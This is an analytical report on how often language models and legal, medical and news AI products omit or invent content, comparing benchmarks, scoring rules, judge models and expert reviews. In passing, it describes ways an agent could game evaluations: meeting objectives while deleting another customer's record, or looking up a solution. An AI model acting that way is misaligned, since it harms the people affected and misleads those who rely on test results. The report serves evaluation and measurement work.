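The first two columns differ mostly because an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, just as a record is correct only if every field is. The median rubric has 55 criteria. If Gemini 4 Argon had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only 13% of tasks (0.963⁵⁵). It passed 27%, so its failures were concentrated in some tasks. If failures were independent, an agent would have to meet 99.8% of criteria to pass 90% of tasks.

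Gemini 4 Argon missed about two criteria in a typical task. Depending on which two it missed, its memo could be almost finished or dangerous, and a supervising lawyer wouldn't have the rubric to help find the gaps. Harvey's strict marking is the better measure for a firm that wants to send out the memo unread, while the share of criteria passed is a better guide to how much a reviewing lawyer will have to add.

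All-or-nothing marking also magnifies mistakes in the rubric. According to Vals AI, Harvey recently removed 17 criteria that no agent could satisfy. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to pass. Rubric errors therefore account for some of the failure rate in earlier results. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* reported that the best score was 14.2% and that 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. Those scores aren't comparable with the later ones.

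### Omissions and inventions in legal memos

Of the top 15 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but also produced the most material hallucinations. A rubric that rewards a memo for including the right points doesn't penalise it for including false ones, so without the extra check for hallucinations, the model would have looked like one of the best.

At the other extreme, Astra for Law 6.2 produced 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about four in 120 tasks. It still failed nearly four-fifths of the tasks, so hallucinations can explain only a small part of its failures. Mostly it left out a required point or handled one inadequately. A reviewer who only checks a memo's statements against the documents will miss most of the problems in memos from the best models.

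There are two reasons for caution about the low figures. The check covers statements about the client's documents but not citations to case law, so it would miss the invented court cases that have got lawyers into trouble. It also relies on an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, which could be more likely to miss errors of a kind it would make itself. Every OpenAI model in the top 15 had at most 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while every other developer's model had at least 0.36. Artificial Analysis chose this checker after comparing it with alternatives, and the difference may well be real, but having lawyers count the material hallucinations in a sample of the memos would help to settle the question.

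Success at one kind of open-ended work is also a poor predictor of success at another. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score Anthropic reported on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects, but Vals AI ranked it 37th of 44 models on the legal tasks, with a score of 5.0%.

### Output that a machine can check

Programs are often easier to check than legal memos, because a bad program often crashes or produces the wrong output when run, while a bad memo can look much like a good one until a lawyer reads it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses automated tests to grade agents on 66 tasks in areas such as software engineering and data processing. An agent succeeds at a task only if its work passes all of that task's tests. This is as strict as Harvey's marking, but nobody has to read the work to apply it.

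A model's failures matter less when its answers are easy to check. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 10% of its attempts, and a test accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one. With 29 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95% (1 − 0.9²⁹). If all 29 fail, the money spent on them is wasted, but the user receives no answer rather than a wrong one.

A model that misunderstands a problem is likely to misunderstand it again, so real attempts aren't fully independent, and extra ones help less than calculated here. But they never make the accepted output worse as long as the test rejects every wrong attempt.

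Artificial Analysis uses two measures in a test of data analysis that show how much such a check is worth. One, pass@5, is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one of five attempts. The other, pass^5, is the share that it gets right in all five. If a model has an independent 60% chance of being right each time, then

pass@5 = 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

pass^5 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

If a firm ran the model five times, at least one answer would be right 99% of the time, but without a perfect automatic check the firm would have no sure way of telling which one. The company ranks models on this test by pass^5 because it considers an AI analyst useful only if people can rely on its answers without rechecking them.

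Most tests do let some wrong output through. If *p* is the chance that an attempt is right, *b* is the share of wrong attempts that the test accepts, and the test accepts every right one, then

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = (1 − *p*) × *b* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

| Wrong attempts that the test accepts | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
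| 1% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 47% |

A test that is good enough for an easy task can be unusable for a hard one. When a model is usually wrong, so many of its attempts are bad that even if the test passes only a small fraction of them, they make up a large share of the accepted answers.

The same reasoning explains why automatic checks help much less with summaries than with programs. Suppose 10% of a model's summaries contain an error, and a firm discards every summary that a detector flags. The hypothetical detector from the discussion of Vectara's leaderboard catches 60% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, so about 4.5% of the remaining summaries would still be bad. A model that writes a wrong program nine times out of ten would have a slightly lower error rate after testing if only one in 200 of its wrong programs passed the tests.

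Programs that pass testing can be more dependable than summaries, even though a language model usually summarises a source text correctly and usually gets a program wrong when it has only a brief. This complicates the popular claim that models are more dependable at summarising than at open-ended generation. Here the quality of the check matters more than whether the model has a source text.

### Proofs in Lean

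Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually strictly with Lean, a program that reads a proof in a formal language and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from what came before. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, along with versions for Lean. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this famous conjecture since the late 1970s.

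The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are fast methods for finding the determinant of a large grid. The proofs establish that no comparable method exists for the permanent. Over ordinary numbers, no fixed power of the grid's size is an upper limit on the number of additions and multiplications needed.

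Finding a proof like this is an extremely open-ended task, since no supplied text contains the answer and nobody knew beforehand what the argument would look like. Similar models still invent facts when they answer from memory. This tendency doesn't make a proof that passes Lean less reliable, however many attempts failed first, because Lean checks every step regardless of how convincing the argument sounds.

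### When passing the test is not enough

Tests check only the cases someone thought to include. Suppose a firm asks a model for a program that calculates the exit fee under the supply contract, and writes two tests. Leaving in January 2027 should cost £12,000, and leaving in April 2027 should cost nothing. A program that ignores the exception for the supplier's material breach will pass both tests, but it will charge customers who owe nothing under that exception. Running the model another 28 times won't help, because the tests can't detect this fault.

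The tests can also be wrong. If whoever wrote them read 01/03/2027 as 3 January instead of 1 March, a test for 1 February would require no fee. It would reject every correct program, and only a program with the same mistake would pass, however many attempts were made. Professional benchmarks have similar problems. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0, with updated tests.

Tests can also miss harmful side effects. If a test checked only whether an agent achieved its objectives, the agent could update the right customer's record, delete someone else's and still get full marks. In AutomationBench-AA, agents carry out tasks in simulated business software, including email, spreadsheets and customer databases. The tasks have both objectives and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores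 zero for the task.

Code can pass every test and still be too clumsy or confusing to keep. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, therefore assesses whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. It combines hidden tests with a rubric, and gives no credit to an agent that looked up the solution. But a language model applies the rubric, so the scores still depend partly on the unreliable judgement that running code was supposed to avoid.

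Lean has a narrower version of the problem. It checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If someone accidentally writes a theorem about whole numbers greater than five and less than three, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about them, because no such numbers exist. A mathematician can usually catch such a mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, which tend to be much shorter than the proof. A business rarely has such a short description of what it wants, and writing down everything a program must do, including the exceptions, can be most of the work.

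## Tests that compare the kinds of task side by side

The failure rates cited so far come from organisations that tested different models, counted different things and used different graders. Vectara found errors in 3.3% of one model's summaries, and Artificial Analysis found that another model got 22% of closed-book questions wrong. This gap doesn't prove that summarising is more dependable, because any of those differences could have caused it.

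The comparison is fairer when one organisation gives the same models both kinds of task, though it still can't make a summary exactly as hard as a quiz question. Having people do the same tasks helps, because their scores give some idea of how hard each task is.

### Google's FACTS suite

Google DeepMind (2025) launched the FACTS Benchmark Suite in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Kaggle, a data science site, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private. Three of the suite's four parts cover the kinds of task this report compares, and the fourth is about images.

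In the grounding part, a model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long response, such as a summary or a rewrite, and must use only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each check whether the document supports every claim in the response. A response fails if any claim is unsupported. Evasive responses also fail, for example if a model is asked why a company's revenue fell and replies only that the company faced challenges. The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the two judges.

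The closed-book part has 2,104 short questions, such as "What is the boiling point of triphosgene?", whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. Google kept only questions that five open-weight models all failed to answer from memory. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly, so declining to answer counts the same as a wrong answer.

The search part has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer. One asks for the month when European regulators gave a special status to a drug identified only by its database number. Every model uses the same search engine, and Google removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

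These are the launch results for eight of the 15 models. All of them are now old, but the comparison between tasks is still useful.

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
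| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, but it did worse when given a document than when answering from memory, contrary to the popular claim. Grok 4, o3 and GPT-4.1 also did worse with a document. The other 11 models did better with one, some by more than 30 points.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 5 points lower on grounding than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 13 points higher on closed-book questions and 20 points higher on search. The drop in grounding is unlikely to be due to chance. A firm that upgraded to the newer model because of its higher overall score could have got less faithful summaries.

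### Does the scoring explain the reversal?

Gemini 3 Pro was wrong in about 22% of the closed-book answers it attempted, while 31% of its grounded responses failed. The higher failure rate for grounded responses mostly reflects how they are scored, because a closed-book answer contains one fact, whereas a grounded response contains many and fails if any of them is unsupported. For the error rate per claim to be as high with a document as without one, about 72% of the claims in the failed responses would have to be unsupported (0.31 × 0.72 ≈ 0.22), which is implausibly high for a model that has the document in its prompt. If each response made ten claims and errors were independent, a 31% failure rate would mean that only 3.6% of claims were unsupported.

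The judges' mistakes also lower the grounding scores. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, and the precision and recall they report can be turned back into counts:

| Judge | Grounded responses wrongly failed | Ungrounded responses wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 | 35 of 68 |
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 | 22 of 68 |

If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%. The judges also passed 42% of ungrounded responses on average, so they miss some real failures as well as rejecting some grounded responses.

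The choice of questions has the opposite effect. Google filtered the closed-book questions for difficulty, but told the people writing the grounding requests to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. Models would probably make fewer errors on everyday questions than on the closed-book ones, so the per-claim comparison exaggerates how much a document helps.

Google's models may also have had an advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using search, drafted the reference answers for the closed-book part, and the researchers kept a question only if Wikipedia supported the draft answer. Three people then checked every answer, and the ranking stayed the same when the researchers used a mixed panel of graders. These checks make a large bias unlikely, but the questions could still favour facts that Gemini models are good at finding.

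FACTS therefore supports the weak form of the claim when errors are counted per statement. It does not support the strong form, because a firm that sends out a long response without reading it needs every statement in it to be right.

As on SimpleQA, models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both got about 16% of the closed-book questions right, but GPT-5 mini abstained on 68% and got about 16% wrong, while Grok 4 Fast got about 70% wrong.

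### Legal work with lawyers as a baseline

In February 2025, Vals AI published a study comparing four legal AI products with a group of independent lawyers. Law firms supplied the documents, the questions and the points that a good answer should contain. The lawyers got the same instructions as the products, had two weeks to reply and thought the work came from an ordinary client.

The products' tasks included redlining, which means marking up changes to a contract, and research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. These are the scores for the five tasks most relevant to the claim:

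| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Harvey | Vincent AI | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 71.1% | 73.2% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| Questions about a document | 70.1% | 89.6% | 94.8% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarisation | 50.3% | 77.2% | 72.1% | 58.9% | 62.4% |
| Redlining | 79.7% | – | 65.0% | 53.6% | – |
| Filings research | 70.1% | – | – | – | 55.2% |

(Vals AI's text gives Harvey 59.4% for redlining, but only the 65.0% in its results table fits the average it reports for the task.)

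All four products beat the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. The lawyers did better at redlining and filings research, the two most open-ended tasks. Harvey, Vincent AI and Oliver each had their lowest score on one of those two tasks. This fits the popular claim, but the gaps between tasks are small. Harvey scored 7 points higher on summaries than on redlining, and Vincent AI scored 5 points higher.

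The comparison has some practical problems. Redlining was partly grounded, since the products usually had a contract or clause to work from. They did worse when they had to read changes from a formatted document. In one task, where a single clause had been added to a contract, Vincent AI couldn't identify the new text, and Harvey found the clause but also flagged many changes that nobody had made. In filings research, the lawyers could use Google and EDGAR's own search, while the products may not have had access to every type of filing. Vendors could withdraw from a task before publication, as Harvey did from filings research, so the published scores may overstate how well the products performed.

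For most tasks, the score is the share of required points that an answer contained. The lawyers' 50.3% for summarisation therefore means they left out about half of what the firms wanted, not that half of what they wrote was wrong. In one answer, the lawyers correctly said that a contract could be ended for breach, but didn't mention that in some cases the other side first had time to fix the breach. All of the products included that condition.

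Such scoring favours long answers. Vals AI found that longer responses tended to score higher on some tasks, and the lawyers wrote the shortest ones. Like the rubrics for legal memos, the scoring also did not penalise invented statements. The study is therefore good evidence that the products omitted less than busy lawyers did, but weak evidence about hallucination.

### What the products missed when extracting

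The products' advantage over the lawyers was smallest on extraction, which should have been the safest task. Harvey beat the lawyers by 4 points and CoCounsel by 2, while Vincent AI and Oliver scored below them. The study gives a margin of about 3 points for each score, which matches one standard error, so even Harvey's lead could easily be chance.

The products did well when a question asked for one clearly labelled clause. For example, all of them could copy out a section headed "Assignment". But when a question asked for any text about disclaimers of warranties, no product found all three of the separate clauses that made up the correct answer. Each found at least one, so a lawyer checking the output against the contract would have seen only genuine disclaimers and no sign that anything was missing.

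They also had trouble when the contract didn't use the term in the question. One question asked for "most favoured nation" clauses, which promise a customer terms as good as anyone else's. The contract contained such a promise about access to staff but didn't use the phrase. CoCounsel and the lawyers found it, Harvey returned something irrelevant, and the other two products found nothing.

The hardest question required extracting 40 fields from three credit agreements. CoCounsel got 61.7% of them right, Vincent AI 40%, the lawyers 39.2%, Harvey 36.7% and Oliver 11.7%. Harvey had the best overall score for extraction, but it did slightly worse than the lawyers on this question, which most resembled a large extraction job. Every question had equal weight in the study, so these 40 fields together counted only as much as a question about a single clause.

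### Legal research eight months later

In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research tested three specialised legal products and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law, later dropping one question. This time the lawyers could use any research tool that didn't involve generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

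The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT 80%. These accuracy scores are higher than any product's extraction score in the February study, even though legal research is much more open-ended.

The figures can't be compared directly, though, because an accuracy score on this test is a share of the available points, with up to three per answer. A product could score 80% by giving 80% perfect answers and 20% worthless ones, or by giving 40% perfect answers and 60% that reached the right conclusion with minor faults. The first product would be far more dangerous to rely on.

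The legal products searched their own databases and ChatGPT searched the web, so the results are better evidence about RAG than about answers from memory alone. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for their sources but were about as accurate.

Lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. One question asked about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers understood that this meant the sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products, some of which took it to be about real estate, scored between 3% and 80%. The products did better on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofits, scoring 80% to 100%. The lawyers scored 18% on it because they gave too little detail about the exceptions.

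Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers by an average of 31 points on 150 questions, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those margins would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, but their actual lead was 5 to 9 points, so the overall scores are safer to use.

### Differences among grounded tasks

Failure rates can also differ greatly between tasks that supply a source text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which tests models on summarising, answering questions from supplied passages, and writing a description of a business from structured data (roughly the reverse of extraction).

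The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives other models' responses to the same source, with hallucinations marked by people, before it assesses a response. With these examples, its balanced accuracy on the clear cases in FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best detector without such examples. It still tends to miss hallucinations. The results below cover 12 models, and the last column pools all their responses.

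| Task | Lowest model | Highest model | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from passages | 0.7% | 12% | 6% |
| Summarising | 7% | 15% | 10% |
| Describing a business from data | 4% | 51% | 19% |
| Summarising FaithBench's difficult texts | 25% | 51% | 40% |

Each rate is the share of responses with a hallucination or no meaningful answer. The rates are higher than a typical user would see because of how the sources were chosen. FaithBench's texts were picked for being hard to judge, and for the other three rows the researchers dropped any source that had caused no hallucinations in six older models.

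This filter probably also makes the first three tasks look more alike than they are. It keeps only unusually hard sources for a task that rarely causes hallucinations, but most sources, including easy ones, for a task that often does. The real gap between answering from passages and describing a business is therefore probably wider than 6% versus 19%.

The choice of model matters much more for some of these tasks than for others. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, made errors in 13% of its ordinary summaries, compared with 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it made errors in 51% of its business descriptions, compared with 4% for Gemini. A firm that tested Llama only on summaries would badly underestimate how often it makes errors when turning database records into product descriptions.

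### Factual and faithful errors in Chinese

*A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, gives 37 models separate scores for avoiding factual and faithful errors in Chinese. Every model did better on faithful errors. The average score was 78 out of 100 for faithful errors and 46 for factual ones. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 100 and 72.

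The gap between the two scores reflects more than whether the model had a source, so it supports the popular claim less strongly than it seems to. HKU Business School counts contradicting the supplied text as a faithful error, but also ignoring an instruction, leaving out something the user required or using the wrong format. The factual part of the test includes questions with false premises, which are designed to induce errors.

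The faithful part may also be quite small. All 37 of its scores are multiples of four, as they would be if it had 25 equally weighted items. In that case, one item could change a model's score by 4 points, and GPT-5 could still make occasional errors in normal use despite its perfect score.

Comparing the results with FACTS shows how much the definition matters:

| Model | Hong Kong, faithful | FACTS, grounding |
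|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 96 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 | 69.9% |
| Grok 4 | 80 | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were nearly perfect on the Hong Kong test but came last of the 15 models on FACTS grounding. This may be because they follow instructions very well but add unsupported details to long responses, and only FACTS checks such responses claim by claim. A buyer looking for the most "faithful" model could reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

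### Do rankings carry over?

The FACTS results suggest that a model's reliability on one kind of task is a weak guide to its reliability on another. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between grounding and closed-book scores is only about 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With so few models, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

Rankings agree better when the tests measure similar things. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first and second on FACTS grounding. They also had the lowest hallucination rates of the models listed in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), at 6.7% for Pro and 6.3% for Flash. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked first on Vectara's new leaderboard when the leaderboard launched. Two tests of summaries can still disagree. When every kind of addition counted as a hallucination, Vectara's older leaderboard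 ordered 16 of the 45 possible pairs of FaithBench's ten models differently from the human labels, and FaithJudge ordered six pairs differently.

How well a model summarises is a poor guide to whether it will guess when it has no source. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 28%. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on FACTS grounding, was more than three times as high, meaning that it nearly always guessed when it didn't know an answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had one of the three lowest rates on AA-Omniscience, at 48%, but hallucinated in over 10% of its summaries of Vectara's new texts.

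Gemini 4 Argon is a more recent example, with a hallucination rate of 4.3% on AA-Omniscience, which tests answering from memory, and 12.1% on Vectara's leaderboard, which tests summarising. The 4.3% is a share of the questions that the model didn't get right, most of which it declined to answer, while the 12.1% is a share of whole summaries. The 7.8-point gap therefore doesn't show that summarising is riskier.

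If Argon gets 45% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, it answers 2.4% of all the questions wrongly (4.3% of the other 55%), and about 5% of its definite answers are wrong. Its published hallucination rate for summaries is nearly three times as high as that 4.3%, at 12.1% per summary. But if each summary contains ten claims and errors are independent, only about 1.3% of the claims are unsupported. With 40 claims per summary, the figure would be 0.3%. Under these assumptions, Argon would be more reliable per statement when summarising than when answering questions.

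## Expert reviews of summaries and answers in medicine, law, science and news

Judge models and rubrics can score thousands of outputs but seldom show how much an error would matter to the person using the document. A doctor who compares a clinical note with the consultation can judge whether a mistake would change the patient's treatment. Specialists have reviewed outputs this way in medicine, law, science and journalism, although in some of the larger studies a model did most of the checking and people verified only a sample.

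Some of these researchers gave a model a text to summarise, and others tested products that search for their own sources, so the error rates the two groups found can't be compared directly.

### Omissions outnumber inventions

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly varying the prompt or workflow. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

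A sentence in a note counted as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. The doctors marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
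| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

Counted per note, there were nine omissions for every hallucination. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because the two have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was (44% against 17%). Omissions still made up 77% of the major errors because they were so much more common.

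*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Of the summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out something clinically relevant, 10% misstated something, and 33% had no errors.

Most of the difference between the 42% and 1.47% rates comes from counting summaries instead of sentences. The notes from the mock consultations averaged 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated, independently of each other, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, quotes a range of hallucination rates from the literature, from 1.47% to 61.6%, that probably also mixes the two ways of counting.

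Few of the errors in the emergency summaries looked dangerous. They averaged 0.57 for potential harm on a scale that goes up to 7, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. But those three occurred in 200 summaries by GPT-4 and an older model, and at that rate 10,000 summaries would contain 150 such errors.

Both medical studies found hallucinations most often in the plan, the part of a note that tells colleagues and patients what to do next. Omissions in the emergency summaries mostly affected the physical examination and the history of the complaint, and over half of the major omissions in the mock consultation notes concerned the patient's current problem. A doctor with little time could therefore check for hallucinations in the plan and omissions in the history.

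Journalists found a similar imbalance in summaries of public meetings. For *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), Hilke Schellmann and a team of journalists and academics gave four chatbots transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York. They used three prompts for summaries of about 200 words and three for about 500, ran each prompt five times, and compared the results with summaries they had written themselves.

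Every chatbot except Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better short summaries than the journalists, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The chatbots' long summaries contained only about half of the facts in the journalists' versions, and more hallucinations than their short ones. ChatGPT-4o was the most reliable, with under 1% of its facts wrong or invented, but its long summaries could still leave out half of what the journalists included.

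The human summaries may be too strict a standard, because CJR defines the relevant facts as whatever those summaries contain. If a second reporter's summary shared only 70% of its facts with the first, a model's score of 50% would look much less alarming. The team spent three to four hours on each long summary, which may explain why nobody wrote a second set.

### Lost qualifications

Some errors are partly omissions and partly inventions. If a trial shows that a drug helped teenagers for 26 weeks and a summary states only that the drug works, the summary omits the limits of the finding and so makes a broader claim than the source does.

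Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) call this overgeneralisation in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. Two specialists in text analysis and science communication looked for conclusions that applied to a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, recoded 100 texts and mostly agreed with the specialists.

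Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, such conclusions appeared in 40 of the summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by Llama 3.3 70B.

One of the Llama summaries shows why this can be serious. The original abstract concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were taking other treatments. Llama's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

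Other changes were much smaller. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a statement linking bariatric surgery to fewer cancers, and this also counted. The whole measure may depend on tense, because in the breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. The rates are therefore good evidence that models drop the cautious style of scientific papers, but they don't show how often a doctor would be misled.

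The paper also overstates its comparisons. About four and a half times as many of Llama 3.3's summaries as abstracts contained a broad conclusion (89 against 20). The paper describes the summaries as 39 times more likely to contain one, but 39 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so they rise steeply as the probability approaches 100%.

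Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more. That was true of ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, and no version of Claude differed significantly from the original abstracts. The researchers tested the newest models in the study in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of them. A firm that summarises research could easily repeat the test on a current model with a few dozen papers from its own field.

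### Which instructions help

Asking a model to be accurate made overgeneralisation worse for most models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request with one that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and another that told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. These are the numbers of summaries, out of 100, with a broad conclusion:

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
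|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The researchers compare the effect to what happens when someone tries not to think of a pink elephant, but didn't test that explanation. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes its output less random, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Many chatbots don't let users change this setting.

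Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* repeats the researchers' advice to ask chatbots to report findings in the past tense. The researchers didn't test this either. It would almost certainly improve a model's score, because the score depends so much on tense, but "dulaglutide was effective and safe" is hardly better than the original error. Asking the model to state the dose, the patients and the length of the trial would address the problem more directly.

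The clinical notes offer some support for instructions of that kind. Asgari and colleagues began one series of experiments with a prompt that called every decision "life or death" and demanded complete accuracy. A later version dropped that line and told GPT-4 what to preserve, such as quantities, drug allergies and symptoms the patient did not have. The table compares these with two other approaches, each over 25 notes:

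| Approach | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General demand for accuracy | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Specific rules on what to keep | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extract a list of facts, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fill in fixed fields, after several revisions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Extracting the facts first was easily the worst approach. It produced over a quarter of the study's hallucinations, so the overall rate of 1.47% averages good and bad designs that no clinic would use together. The best approach for avoiding omissions gave the model named fields to fill, much like an extraction schema. Its first version had 61 major omissions, so the format alone didn't prevent them.

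The team changed several instructions at once between versions, so it is impossible to tell which one helped. It also measured the improvement on the same consultations it had used to revise the prompts, so the final figures are probably somewhat better than a clinic would get with new patients.

### When the tool chooses what to read

A hospital record may contain hundreds of notes, whereas a mock consultation fits easily into a prompt. In a preprint of August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues studied how Epic's IP Insights, a commercial tool built into the software that hospitals use for patient records, handles long records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool produced 706 summaries in a health system with seven hospitals.

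The researchers split the summaries into "atomic content units", each roughly a single fact, and built an automatic detector to check them. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and tested it against physicians' judgements on another five. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in the remaining 671 summaries as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary.

The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 units in the test. If it was wrong equally often outside the test, the true rate would be between about 9% and 15%, depending on whether its mistakes were false alarms or misses. Five summaries are a very small sample, so one unusual patient could change the result. A wrong ward number also counts as much in the rate as an invented allergy.

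This is eight times the rate per sentence in the mock consultations, but the studies differ in almost everything, including the model, source length, unit of measurement and checker. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Epic's tool is eight times worse than GPT-4.

On average the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's notes. Yesil Science calls this ignoring the record, which is a fair description of how the tool treated the notes, but it doesn't mean the summaries left out 94% of the important information. Hospital notes repeat each other, so a few well-chosen ones could cover most of what the next doctor needs. They could also miss an allergy recorded in only one old note, and a reviewer who compared the summary with just the notes the tool used would not find that omission.

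The tool was also inconsistent in the content it chose. When it summarised the same case twice, the summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Both could be faithful to the record but include different facts from it. A doctor who had checked one summary would still need to check the other.

### Claims that the cited source doesn't support

Products that search the web can also attribute a statement to a page that doesn't contain it, as models often did in HalluHard. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, studied this in news with the BBC for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs.

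In the EBU–BBC study of AI assistants, 45% of answers about news had at least one significant issue, defined as something that could materially mislead the user. The figure rises to 81% when minor problems are included, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, while 20% had major factual errors, including out-of-date information.

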